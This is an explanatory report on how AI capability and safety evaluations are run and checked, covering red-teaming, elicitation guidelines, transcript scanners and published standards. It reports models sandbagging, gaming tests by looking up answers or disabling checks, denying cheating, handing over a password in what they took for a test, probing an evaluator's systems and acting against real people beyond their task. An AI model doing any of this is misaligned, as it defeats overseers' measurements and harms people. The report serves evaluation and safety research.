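Language models seem to fail in regular ways. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked widely on other models, which would not have happened if each model's weaknesses were unrelated. But the patterns are probably more specific than the categories people use to describe them. Dziemian and colleagues sorted their contestants' attempts into 27 strategies, and 24 of these had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. The average attempt combined about four strategies, which blurs the differences between them. Even so, somebody who knew only the list would have had little idea which strategy to try first.

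Feedback on an attack is quick, and when the attack works it is usually clear, because the tester can see the harmful output. The feedback is somewhat noisy, since a successful attack often fails when someone repeats it on the same model. Only about 13% of the attacks contestants submitted passed, although they could see the agent's response before asking for a verdict, so they were either poor at telling when they had succeeded or didn't much care. They could still learn from the verdicts. A red-teamer with years of this kind of practice could well have sound intuitions about where to look.

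When testers find no failures, they can't tell from that result alone whether the model is safe or they looked in the wrong places. Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally let through almost no attacks. Most failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to each defence. The original evaluators had generally relied on old attacks or on general-purpose tools with small budgets, and they could not have known from their results that this testing was inadequate.

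A short calculation shows what they were missing. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model has a serious failure, and let s be the chance that the search would find it if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the failure exists is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular failure, and then searches for it and finds nothing, the remaining chance depends on how good the search was. If the search had a 90% chance of finding the failure when it was there, the remaining chance is about 9%. If the search had only a 30% chance, it is about 41%. So the tester's confidence should depend heavily on how likely the search was to find the failure, and the tester can't learn that from an empty search.

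Acting on a hunch can hide the evidence that it is wrong. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A milder version of this can happen in red-teaming, where someone who is sure that a certain kind of attack is a waste of time will never try it, and so won't find out whether it works.

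Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals are often expert in some parts of their job but not others. Their example was financial auditors, who may be good with hard figures such as money owed by customers but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A red-teamer may similarly be good at choosing the next attack but bad at judging whether any weaknesses remain. Red-teamers are unlikely to notice this gap in their own skill, because an unfounded intuition can feel as certain as a sound one.

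One way to supply the missing feedback is to plant failures on purpose and count how many a tester finds. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. They used the models to compare tools for an automated investigator, but a company could also give them to human testers. The results would depend on how the behaviours were planted. The automated investigator did better when models had learned the behaviour from made-up documents than from demonstrations, and further training against confession made the behaviour harder to find. A tester might therefore find 90% of the easier plants but only 30% of the failures that arise by accident. If a model was as likely as not to have an accidental failure and the tester found nothing, the tester would report a 9% chance that a failure remained,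 when the true figure was 41%.

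## How do evaluators tell a real result from an artifact?

An evaluator who sees a low score faces the same doubt as a red-teamer who finds nothing. High scores can also mislead, because a model can reach the right answer in a way the test's designers didn't intend. Evaluators increasingly use other models to help them read the transcripts and find out what happened.

### Faults that lower or raise a score

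Many faults that lower a score are mundane. METR's 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation give the example of a scaffold that accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions. A slow model server can also spoil a run, because whatever the agent was doing may time out while it waits for the model to reply. The scoring software also records refusals as failures.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases that other evaluators had documented. In many tests of agents, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. On one hacking test, researchers raised the score by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one of its own sets of tasks.

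High scores often come from leaked answers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, discovered that agents had found the flag for one of its hacking challenges in a configuration file. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that were given questions to research online. Some found the benchmark's dataset, noted that it was for testing AI systems, and copied the answers. CAISI reports that scores fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

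### When a model notices the test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would count against it, so it should deliberately answer wrongly, which researchers call sandbagging. On another occasion, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and its score was the same as if it had never considered doing so.

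Noticing a test can also make a model more willing to do something. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of labelled transcripts, includes one in which a model hesitated to hand over an email account's password. The model then decided that the account was probably fictitious, because the files seemed to belong to a controlled test, and gave the password. An evaluator who counted this as evidence of how the model treats real passwords could be wrong.

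Small details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test of harmful behaviour whose error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which the test's makers discovered only later. Dubois and colleagues, who work at AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, suggest searching transcripts for words such as "test", "scenario" and "roleplay". But a model can notice a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting any differently, and they list how best to detect this awareness as an open question.

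A transcript may not be enough to tell a real result from an artifact. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that the same failed run could be an honest mistake by one model and sandbagging by another. To distinguish the two cases, an evaluator needs to know what each model can do in other circumstances.

### METR's guidelines, step by step

METR wrote its guidelines mainly for tests of whether a model can carry out long tasks on its own. In AXRP's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder said that a benchmark is usually just a dataset, whereas METR had in mind a protocol that also covers how to run the test. Evaluators can study and improve the model's performance on a development set of tasks, and they use a separate test set to produce the score.

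The evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, put it in the best scaffold available, and use whichever version performs best. Then they read the failures on the development set and sort them into three categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on nearly all tasks | The model refuses, or the scaffold cuts off the instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
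| Real | No fix is obvious | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after a serious attempt to fix it on the development set |
| Trade-off | A fix that helps on this task may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and leave whatever failures remain |

METR also provides a stopping rule, which the early red-teamers lacked. Evaluators keep working on the development set until no spurious failures remain and they have either dealt with every major type of failure, or dealt with the five most important and found that new types are appearing.

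After running the test set, the evaluators look for red flags. Success should fall as tasks get harder. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and any success on very hard tasks suggests that a lucky guess can score well. Large swings between runs of the same task are also suspicious, as in METR's example of a model that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. A model that does much better on the development set than on the test set may have an overfitted scaffold.

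METR is particularly wary of evaluators who want a low score, since a developer might prefer its model to look less dangerous. It says that researchers' decisions to exclude or repeat runs should never reduce the total score, and it treats a significant drop after such decisions as evidence that someone is gaming the test.

Finally, the evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to do significantly better. METR suggests checking this later by having another team try. Without that check, the declaration depends on what the evaluators know. The team that scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% on CORE-Bench could have honestly made the same declaration before anyone tried Claude Code.

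METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure are distinct. In its *Autonomy evals guide*, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, but warned that misclassifying failures could make the result too high or too low.

### One failed run in two categories

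In one of METR's labelled transcripts, a model had to train another model to 90% accuracy. It tried several designs, repeatedly hit time limits, and said it could not continue. It had used only 50.2% of its token budget, and both people and other models had completed the task.

This run fits entries on two of METR's lists. The list of spurious failures includes giving up with plenty of budget left, and the list of trade-offs includes a model abandoning an approach too easily instead of fixing its mistakes.

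Suppose a test set has 20 tasks. The model passes nine and fails 11, and in four of the failures it gives up early like this. The evaluators could reasonably report any of these scores:

| Decision about the four runs | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious, counted as successes | 13 | 65% |
| Spurious, rerun with a reminder of the remaining budget, and two succeed | 11 | 55% |
| Trade-off, with a fix already tried on the development set | 9 | 45% |

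If the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50%, the evaluators' choice of category would determine whether it had to add them. METR's criterion is that a spurious failure should recur in the same direction, so the evaluators would check how the model behaves on other tasks. A reminder should help everywhere if the model always gives up too soon, but it could make some runs worse if the model sometimes gives up too soon and sometimes wastes its budget on a hopeless approach.

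Whoever applies that test has to recognise a hopeless approach, which takes the same judgement about when to persist that red-teamers found hard to explain. METR also allows an outside reviewer to check the sorting. But the reviewer mainly confirms that each remaining failure has an explanation and an allowed category, so all three scores in the table could pass.

Tools cause similar disputes. METR lists broken tools as spurious failures. But it treats a browser's failure to display part of one web page as a trade-off, even though it "seems like a bug", because evaluators could otherwise keep adding fixes for individual test tasks until the scaffold was useless for anything else.

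### How often models cheat

CAISI calls it cheating when a model solves a task in a way the evaluator did not intend, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator wanted. In late 2025, CAISI used an AI-based tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people then checked each successful case.

On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, CAISI found that GPT-5 had looked up the answer online in three cases and o3 in one. On 498 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied the fix from a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed five tasks without properly fixing anything, for example by disabling the failing check. On a third benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular bug, but instead sent it random data until it stopped responding.

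Successful cheating was rare on most of these benchmarks, but attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts at the tasks, but none of the guesses were right.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives newer results from AISI's own hacking tests, in which every model tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 attempts in 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Its staff also review transcripts by hand and believe that no undetected cheating has inflated AISI's published results.

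AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. But CAISI cites a study in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more. These findings are compatible, since a model has more reason to look for a shortcut when it can't find an honest solution. AISI once misconfigured a task, making it unsolvable, and the model it was testing ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

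When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence of cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

When evaluators catch a model cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold.

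| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can underrate a model that might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have done so. Discarding the runs avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

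METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Some cheating reflects badly written rules. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up Cybench answers. On another benchmark, it had forbidden them to look up any further information about a vulnerability, although it considered reading the program's source code reasonable. It has since rewritten these rules, and it now runs programming tests offline and lets models reach only approved websites during hacking tests. Closing a loophole can also remove a legitimate method, so evaluators who tighten the rules too far will underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker.

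### Using models to read transcripts

A single test can produce hundreds of long transcripts, more than most teams can read. Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps for automating part of the work. Evaluators decide what they want to know, organise the transcripts, read a sample, narrow the question, build a scanner, check it against human labels, and use the results. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in transcripts, such as a word search or a language model asked to judge what happened.

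Their worked example began with an unexpectedly low score on Cybench. They read some of the failed runs and found that models had called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many of these refusals because their wording varied, so they wrote definitions of four degrees of refusal and had a language model apply them. At first, the grading model sometimes tried to solve the hacking challenge itself instead of grading the transcript.

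The finished scanner agreed almost perfectly with human labels. Other scanners have done less well on harder questions.

| What the scanner looked for | Result against human labels |
|---|---|
| Refusals in hacking tests (Dubois and colleagues) | F1 score of 0.998 |
| Faulty tasks, using GPT-5 (Kirgis and colleagues) | Found 92% of them; 66% of its flags were right |
| Faulty tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Kirgis and colleagues) | Found 96% of them; 73% of its flags were right |
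| Cheating and sandbagging (METR) | The best found 80% to 90%, while wrongly flagging 5% of innocent runs |

The F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A single researcher labelled the refusals. The team thought this was acceptable because refusals are fairly easy to recognise.

The researchers later noticed models abandoning tasks with the excuse that the task was unsolvable or its software was broken, and they added this behavior to that scanner's definition of an indirect refusal. The claim is probably an excuse in most cases, but AISI has run an unsolvable task by mistake, and CORE-Bench had a task whose data had disappeared. The scanner would label a correct report of such a fault a refusal, and the evaluators might then try to make the model more cooperative instead of repairing the task.

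Kirgis and colleagues used scanners to look for faults in the test itself. They studied the airline section of τ-bench, in which a model acts as a customer service agent and must follow a written policy. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they removed these tasks, the average chance of a model completing a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models.

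These averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Broken tasks would explain such a low score, but the researchers had also started by looking for tasks that almost every model failed. That search could have picked out some tasks that were merely hard, so the conclusion depends on the researchers' reading of each task. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same 50 tasks by hand and disagreed with the researchers about nine. The human labels used to measure a scanner's accuracy are therefore open to dispute.

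The share of a scanner's flags that are correct also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a scanner finds 85% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, roughly in line with METR's best. If 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, it flags 85 of them and 45 honest runs, so about two-thirds of its flags are right. If only ten do, it flags eight or nine of them and about 50 honest runs, so only about 15% are right. In either case, someone has to read the flagged transcripts.

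METR's figures for detecting sandbagging are probably too optimistic. METR found no clear natural examples, so it told a model to sandbag and removed mentions of this instruction from the model's reasoning. The resulting behaviour was often obvious. METR also thinks that some sandbagging would leave no trace in a transcript.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a scanner that over-reports cheating, reading what it reports, and then narrowing its instructions. CAISI's own scanner became much more reliable once it had the intended solution to each task, because hacking challenges hide their flags in so many ways that an honest solution can look like a shortcut.

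Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that a scanner needs checking as much as the test did, which leads to an infinite regress. They answer that looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than doing the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read transcripts competently. This is a good reason to use scanners, although it applies less well to behaviour that nobody has defined yet.

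### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins described a similar circle in a 1985 book on how scientists repeat one another's experiments. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Their results counted against Weber only if their detectors worked. But to know whether a detector worked, physicists had to know whether there were waves for it to find, which was the question in dispute. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments alone could not end it, and that the physicists settled the question partly by deciding whose work to trust.

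Evaluators can get into the same circle, because a low score shows that a model can't do a task only if the elicitation was good, and the usual sign of good elicitation is that the model succeeds. When the model fails, evaluators lack their best evidence that they tested it properly. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published by AISI researchers in 2025, makes a similar point about pass rates.

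Evaluators can check a success by reading the transcript, but METR came close to the regress with high scores too. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models partly because of the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI progress. This was sensible, but if a model really were far ahead of the trend, the same reasoning would make a correct measurement look like a fault in the test.

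The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied to Collins in 1994 that scientists can check an instrument without first settling the disputed question. Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars and confirming that the detectors registered them. Weber objected that real waves might produce a different kind of signal, which his method of analysis would catch and theirs would miss. Some critics then applied his method to their own data and still found nothing. They also found mistakes in his work. In one case, because of a time-zone error, he had reported simultaneous signals from two detectors whose recordings were about four hours apart.

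Franklin concluded that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. Collins maintained that calibration works only if the known signal is similar enough to the unknown one, and that somebody has to judge whether it is.

For models, the nearest equivalent to a calibration pulse is a password-locked model, which developers train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. METR suggested, but did not firmly require, running the whole evaluation on such a model without the password. If the evaluators still recover its full ability, their methods can overcome at least one kind of hidden ability. Collins's objection applies too, because a model that underperforms for some other reason may not respond to the same methods.

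METR also recommends trying the procedure on a well-known model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is about right. This should expose a broken scaffold or a faulty grader, but it can't show that the procedure suits a newer model. For example, testing GPT-4 would not have revealed that some models in 2026 keep improving over tens of millions of tokens.

Evaluators can check the task itself by having a person or another model complete it with the same tools, which would have exposed AISI's unsolvable task. A second team can also try to beat the first team's score. This is the closest equivalent to repeating an experiment with separate equipment, but it is a weaker check if both teams start from the same scaffold and have learned the same habits. METR would also compare the evaluators' predictions with what the model can later do, although the developer may have released it by then.

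Franklin seems to be right that checks like these can break the circle. An evaluator would have good grounds for believing a low score after recovering the hidden skills of several password-locked models and seeing a second team fail to beat that score. But METR suggested these checks in 2024 as additions to an evaluation, and a report that contains only a score and a list of settings includes none of this evidence.

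### Known faults and new ones

Checklists and scanners work best on faults that someone has already seen. A simple program can search every transcript for "command not found" and show which tools were missing. Once CAISI knew that models could crash a server without using the intended bug, it prohibited this and told models they would fail if they did it.

A checklist can also catch a fault that nobody has described, if the fault leaves an odd pattern. CAISI sometimes set its scanner to flag any successful solution that differed from the intended one, which could expose a new way of cheating. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. METR's red flags for low scores work similarly.

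A fault that lowers performance in every run may leave no odd pattern in the results. If the token budget is always too small, success can still fall smoothly as tasks get harder, repeated runs can agree, and the development and test sets can give similar scores. The results would look like a sound test of a weaker model. The evaluator would have to try a larger budget to find the mistake, with no sign that one was needed.

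Other faults lie outside the transcript. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose team had found the errors in CORE-Bench's marking. Kirgis and Kapoor, who had argued that reading transcripts was necessary, had helped to build the leaderboard. The researchers behind the 2026 paper found the three errors in public files, without running any agents. On the airline test, a grader error made a general-purpose agent appear to do much worse than a specialised one. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced all three errors and disclosed them within five weeks. Evaluators can now add the grading code to their checklists, but someone had to suspect it before they knew to include it.

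## How much of elicitation practice has been written down?

METR published its elicitation guidelines in 2024, and public bodies have since written several documents. In 2025 the AI Security Institute put its staff's practice into a checklist, and the European Union published a code that commits AI companies to standards for testing their most capable models. NIST, the American standards body, released a draft on benchmark testing in early 2026. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations built.

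One way to judge how much these documents capture is to imagine two competent teams that have read them but never spoken to each other. The teams would carry out some instructions in nearly the same way, but for others each would have to rely on its own experience.

### Separate data, records and repeated trials

The Network's firmest rule, meant to prevent overfitting, is that evaluators divide the questions into three sets that don't overlap. METR separates only a development set and a test set. Under the Network's rule, evaluators try things by hand on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, then compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which nobody should look at until the tuning is over. The Network calls failure to keep the data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes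 in elicitation.

Two teams would both follow this rule, but on a small benchmark it has a price. With 40 questions, a team might use three for exploration, 28 for tuning and nine for the final score. If the model gets about half of the nine right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 9) ≈ 0.33,

or 33 percentage points either way. With all 40 questions it would be about 15 points. A footnote in the Network's document calls the percentages a rule of thumb and explains that the number of questions in a set usually matters more than its share of the total. A team with thousands of questions can therefore tune on a small fraction of them. A team with 40 has to choose between tuning properly and measuring precisely.

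The rule also becomes harder to apply when the final run goes wrong. The Network wants evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs, document any fault and decide whether to rerun the affected part. Correcting a wrong answer key seems harmless, but rewording an instruction that the model misread would be a form of tuning on the evaluation set. One team might reword it and another might leave the failure in the score.

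There is less room for disagreement about record-keeping. Evaluators keep a log of every change, the settings they tried and discarded, the full transcripts, the exact version of the code and model, and the name of the company that ran the model, since the same model can have different capabilities when served by different providers. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the failed experiments. Records like these preserve the failed attempts that red-teamers tend to keep in their heads. A newcomer could learn a lot from them, if the reasons the evaluators gave for their decisions were the real ones.

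The Network's guidance also includes repeated trials, since a model's answers can vary even when its randomness setting is zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. The Network doesn't fix the number of trials, which evaluators have to balance against their budget. Extra trials reduce only part of the uncertainty. Running nine questions 20 times each gives a much better estimate of how the model does on those nine, but gives little information about how it would do on others.

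Evaluators then have to combine the trials into a score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, and gets five attempts at each:

| How the evaluators score a problem | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the attempts | 0.3 | 30% |
| Passed if any attempt succeeds | 1 − 0.7⁵ | 83% |
| Passed if at least three attempts succeed | 10(0.3³)(0.7²) + 5(0.3⁴)(0.7) + 0.3⁵ | 16% |

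The Network tells evaluators to choose the method that fits what they want to measure, and to report their choice. The 83% is probably the most relevant figure if the concern is an attacker who can try repeatedly and see what works, but it would badly mislead a company that wants a dependable assistant. Two teams with the same transcripts could both follow the Network's instruction and publish very different scores.

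### Where judgement takes over

The Network says that evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but it doesn't require them to give every model the same prompt. Identical prompts make sense for some comparisons, but to learn what a model can do at its best, evaluators need a prompt that suits it. The document lists things they can adjust, such as ambiguous wording, formatting and the amount of reasoning. It also lists signs of trouble to look for in transcripts, such as misread instructions and subtle refusals. It gives little guidance on which adjustment to try first or how many to try.

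It also lacks a stopping rule like METR's. Instead, evaluators alternate between small debugging runs and larger ones until they are confident they have set up the test correctly. That confidence may be a useful sign in an experienced evaluator, but a beginner could feel it after the first run that finishes without an error.

In another check, which relies less on confidence, evaluators compare their early results with scores from the developer or from other published tests, and investigate any substantial difference. This can reveal that a provider is serving a damaged or heavily compressed version of the model, but not that everyone is making the same mistake. For example, a second team that ran Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent would have matched the leaderboard's 42% and found no difference to investigate.

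The Network says it knows of no robust way to avoid unintended refusals, and it treats measuring a model's unspoken awareness of being tested as an open research question. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and what evaluators with little money should do first. France's institute has since addressed the last question by suggesting that evaluators work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, then run light tests to see whether more thorough ones are worthwhile. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice. It is sensible, but a light test may find nothing because it elicited the model badly.

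The AI Security Institute's checklist has a section on "elicitation craftsmanship". It covers how to design prompts and scaffolds, how to find and fix egregious failures, whether the model is using its tools properly, and whether researchers have exhausted the prompting techniques that could improve performance. Two teams would agree about fixing a tool that crashes every time, but they would probably disagree about when they had exhausted the prompts, because someone can always think of another one.

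The institute leaves the more intuitive parts of the work to evolving norms, which a working group coordinates. It hasn't explained whether it left these parts out of the checklist because they were changing too fast or because nobody could put them into words. Having a working group suggests that the institute expects people to be able to discuss them, so some of the norms may be relational knowledge on its way to becoming rules. But the arrangement would also suit Collins's collective knowledge, which newcomers pick up by taking part.

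The AI Security Institute has been more successful at putting routine work into software. Its Engineering Playbook describes the systems it built over two years for testing models, and links to open-source code where it exists. The institute suggests that an organisation starting from scratch could use the Playbook's five layers as a plan for its own testing platform. The Network also recommends ready-made testing software, because evaluators who write everything themselves introduce more errors. This way, a new team can get logging and error handling without learning to build them, and has more time to decide what to try on the model.

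### What the Network left out

The Network's document covers tests, mainly of capability, that a program or another model grades, and it assumes that evaluators are using a test somebody else built. It excludes red-team testing, agentic evaluations (in which a model uses tools over many steps) and assessments that need a specialist to judge the model's work. It also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, and emerging open-world evaluations. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results either.

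In several of these areas, testers depend heavily on practice. Red-teamers have trouble explaining how they choose an attack, and METR's evaluators could not settle on one figure for GPT-5.6 Sol even with all the transcripts. One possible reading is that the Network wrote down only the easy part.

The Network gives a more modest reason: new third-party evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and later publications may cover the other areas. According to the AI Security Institute, this was the Network's first best-practice document, and members will focus particularly on agents in the next ones. The document also came from an effort to find common ground. The Institute reported that members concentrated on building consensus and identifying open questions at workshops in San Diego in 2025. Ten members are likely to agree first on matters that are already fairly settled.

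The list of exclusions partly supports this explanation. It includes studies of how much a model helps people, which mostly require designing a controlled trial, and researchers in other fields have been writing manuals on that for decades. The Network would have had little reason to exclude these studies if it had been avoiding tacit skill. Written guidance also exists for agents, and the Network refers readers to METR's protocol, the NIST draft and two research papers. It suggests further reading on helpfulness studies and open-world evaluations too, but none on red-teaming, specialist assessment or tests of a model's tendencies. This is a small sign that written guidance is thinner in those last three areas, although the Network may not have looked for any.

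The document's limited first scope therefore explains most of the exclusions better than any difficulty in writing things down. Either way, the exclusions matter to someone relying on the document today. The big elicitation gaps on CORE-Bench, InterCode-CTF and Meta's buffer-overflow tests all closed when evaluators gave the model better tools or a better scaffold, and the Network left scaffold design to other documents. Its next document will be a better test of whether this skill can be written down. If the Network can specify which scaffold to try for which kind of task, and when to abandon it, then much of the skill just hadn't been written down yet.

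NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) covers some matters specific to agents, including scaffold design. The Network took three principles from it: make results comparable, keep test conditions close to real use, and control costs. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and described adoption as voluntary. In July, the Network was still citing it as an initial public draft.

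### The EU's standard and its list of credentials

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Appendix 3.2 requires their methods to minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. It suggests adjusting the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and training the model further. Companies must at least match the elicitation skill of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffold the model is likely to have in ordinary use.

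These are standards for the result, and the appendix gives no procedure for meeting them. There is a good argument for leaving one out. The AI Security Institute found that larger token budgets rarely changed results until late 2025, so a budget fixed in the code in July 2025 could have been too small within months, whereas a "state of the art" standard can rise as elicitation methods improve. But a company can't tell whether it has reached the state of the art without knowing how well others elicit similar models, and its competitors may keep their best methods secret.

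Outsiders can more easily check which techniques a company used. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compares the requirements of Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers had reported about their tests. It records details such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer can use every technique on such a list and still use them poorly.

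Matching an attacker's abilities is also difficult because, as the AI Security Institute points out, malicious users differ in technical skill, specialist knowledge and access to computing power. Evaluators therefore have to decide which attacker to imitate. Imitating one closely can also be dangerous. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff gave agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people, far beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. Evaluators who restrict access this way have to estimate how much better the model would do for an attacker without the restriction, and the code gives them no method for that.

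For the evaluators themselves, Appendix 3.4 lists qualifications that indicate technical expertise or knowledge of the risk:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience;
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

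A team should combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, so biologists who had never tested a model would not be enough. But a person could have any of these qualifications without having shown that they can get a model's best performance out of it. Designing a widely used test comes closest, but that is a different skill from getting a model to do well on one. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations", but does not specify how a company should check this. A company that searches early and finds nobody adequately qualified can go without outside evaluators, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

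The code is more specific about resources. It describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies should also provide access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. These conditions probably help a good evaluator more than another page of instructions would. Palisade and METR have both spent weeks tuning scaffolds, so 20 days is realistic, though a poor evaluator could use all of it on the wrong scaffold.

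The code therefore relies on credentials and resources, while the Network relies on instructions. Both may need frequent revision. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices that developers and others use to manage risk and oversee the most capable models. It proposed new practices that it hoped could later inform formal standards, but did not try to make them mandatory.

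### Whether following the documents improves results

Nobody seems to have given the same document to two teams and compared what they did, so the middle column of this table is an estimate.

| Instruction | Would two competent teams carry it out alike? | What judgement remains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tuning questions separate from the final ones (Network) | Yes, apart from the sizes | How to divide a small benchmark, and which late repairs count as tuning |
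| Record every change, its reason and its effect (Network) | Yes | Which changes to try |
| Run several trials of each question (Network) | Partly | How many, and how to combine them |
| Read transcripts of failed or odd runs (Network) | Partly | What looks odd, and what caused it |
| Fix egregious failures (AI Security Institute) | Yes, for obvious faults | Whether a subtler failure is the model's own |
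| Exhaust useful prompting techniques (AI Security Institute) | No | When to stop |
| Match the elicitation skill of likely attackers (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*) | No | Which attackers, and what they could do |

There also seems to be no published test of whether evaluators who follow any of these documents get more accurate scores than those who don't. METR had not confirmed its guidelines by experiment when it published them. The AI Security Institute explained the reasoning behind its protocol but published no comparison of results before and after adopting it.

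Some individual instructions have indirect support. Evaluators have raised scores by reading transcripts and fixing the problems they found. In one case, installing missing software added 10% on a hacking test. Reading transcripts can therefore help when someone does it well, but these cases don't show how much a team improves by being told to do it, because the people who found the problems were mostly experienced and might have read the transcripts anyway.

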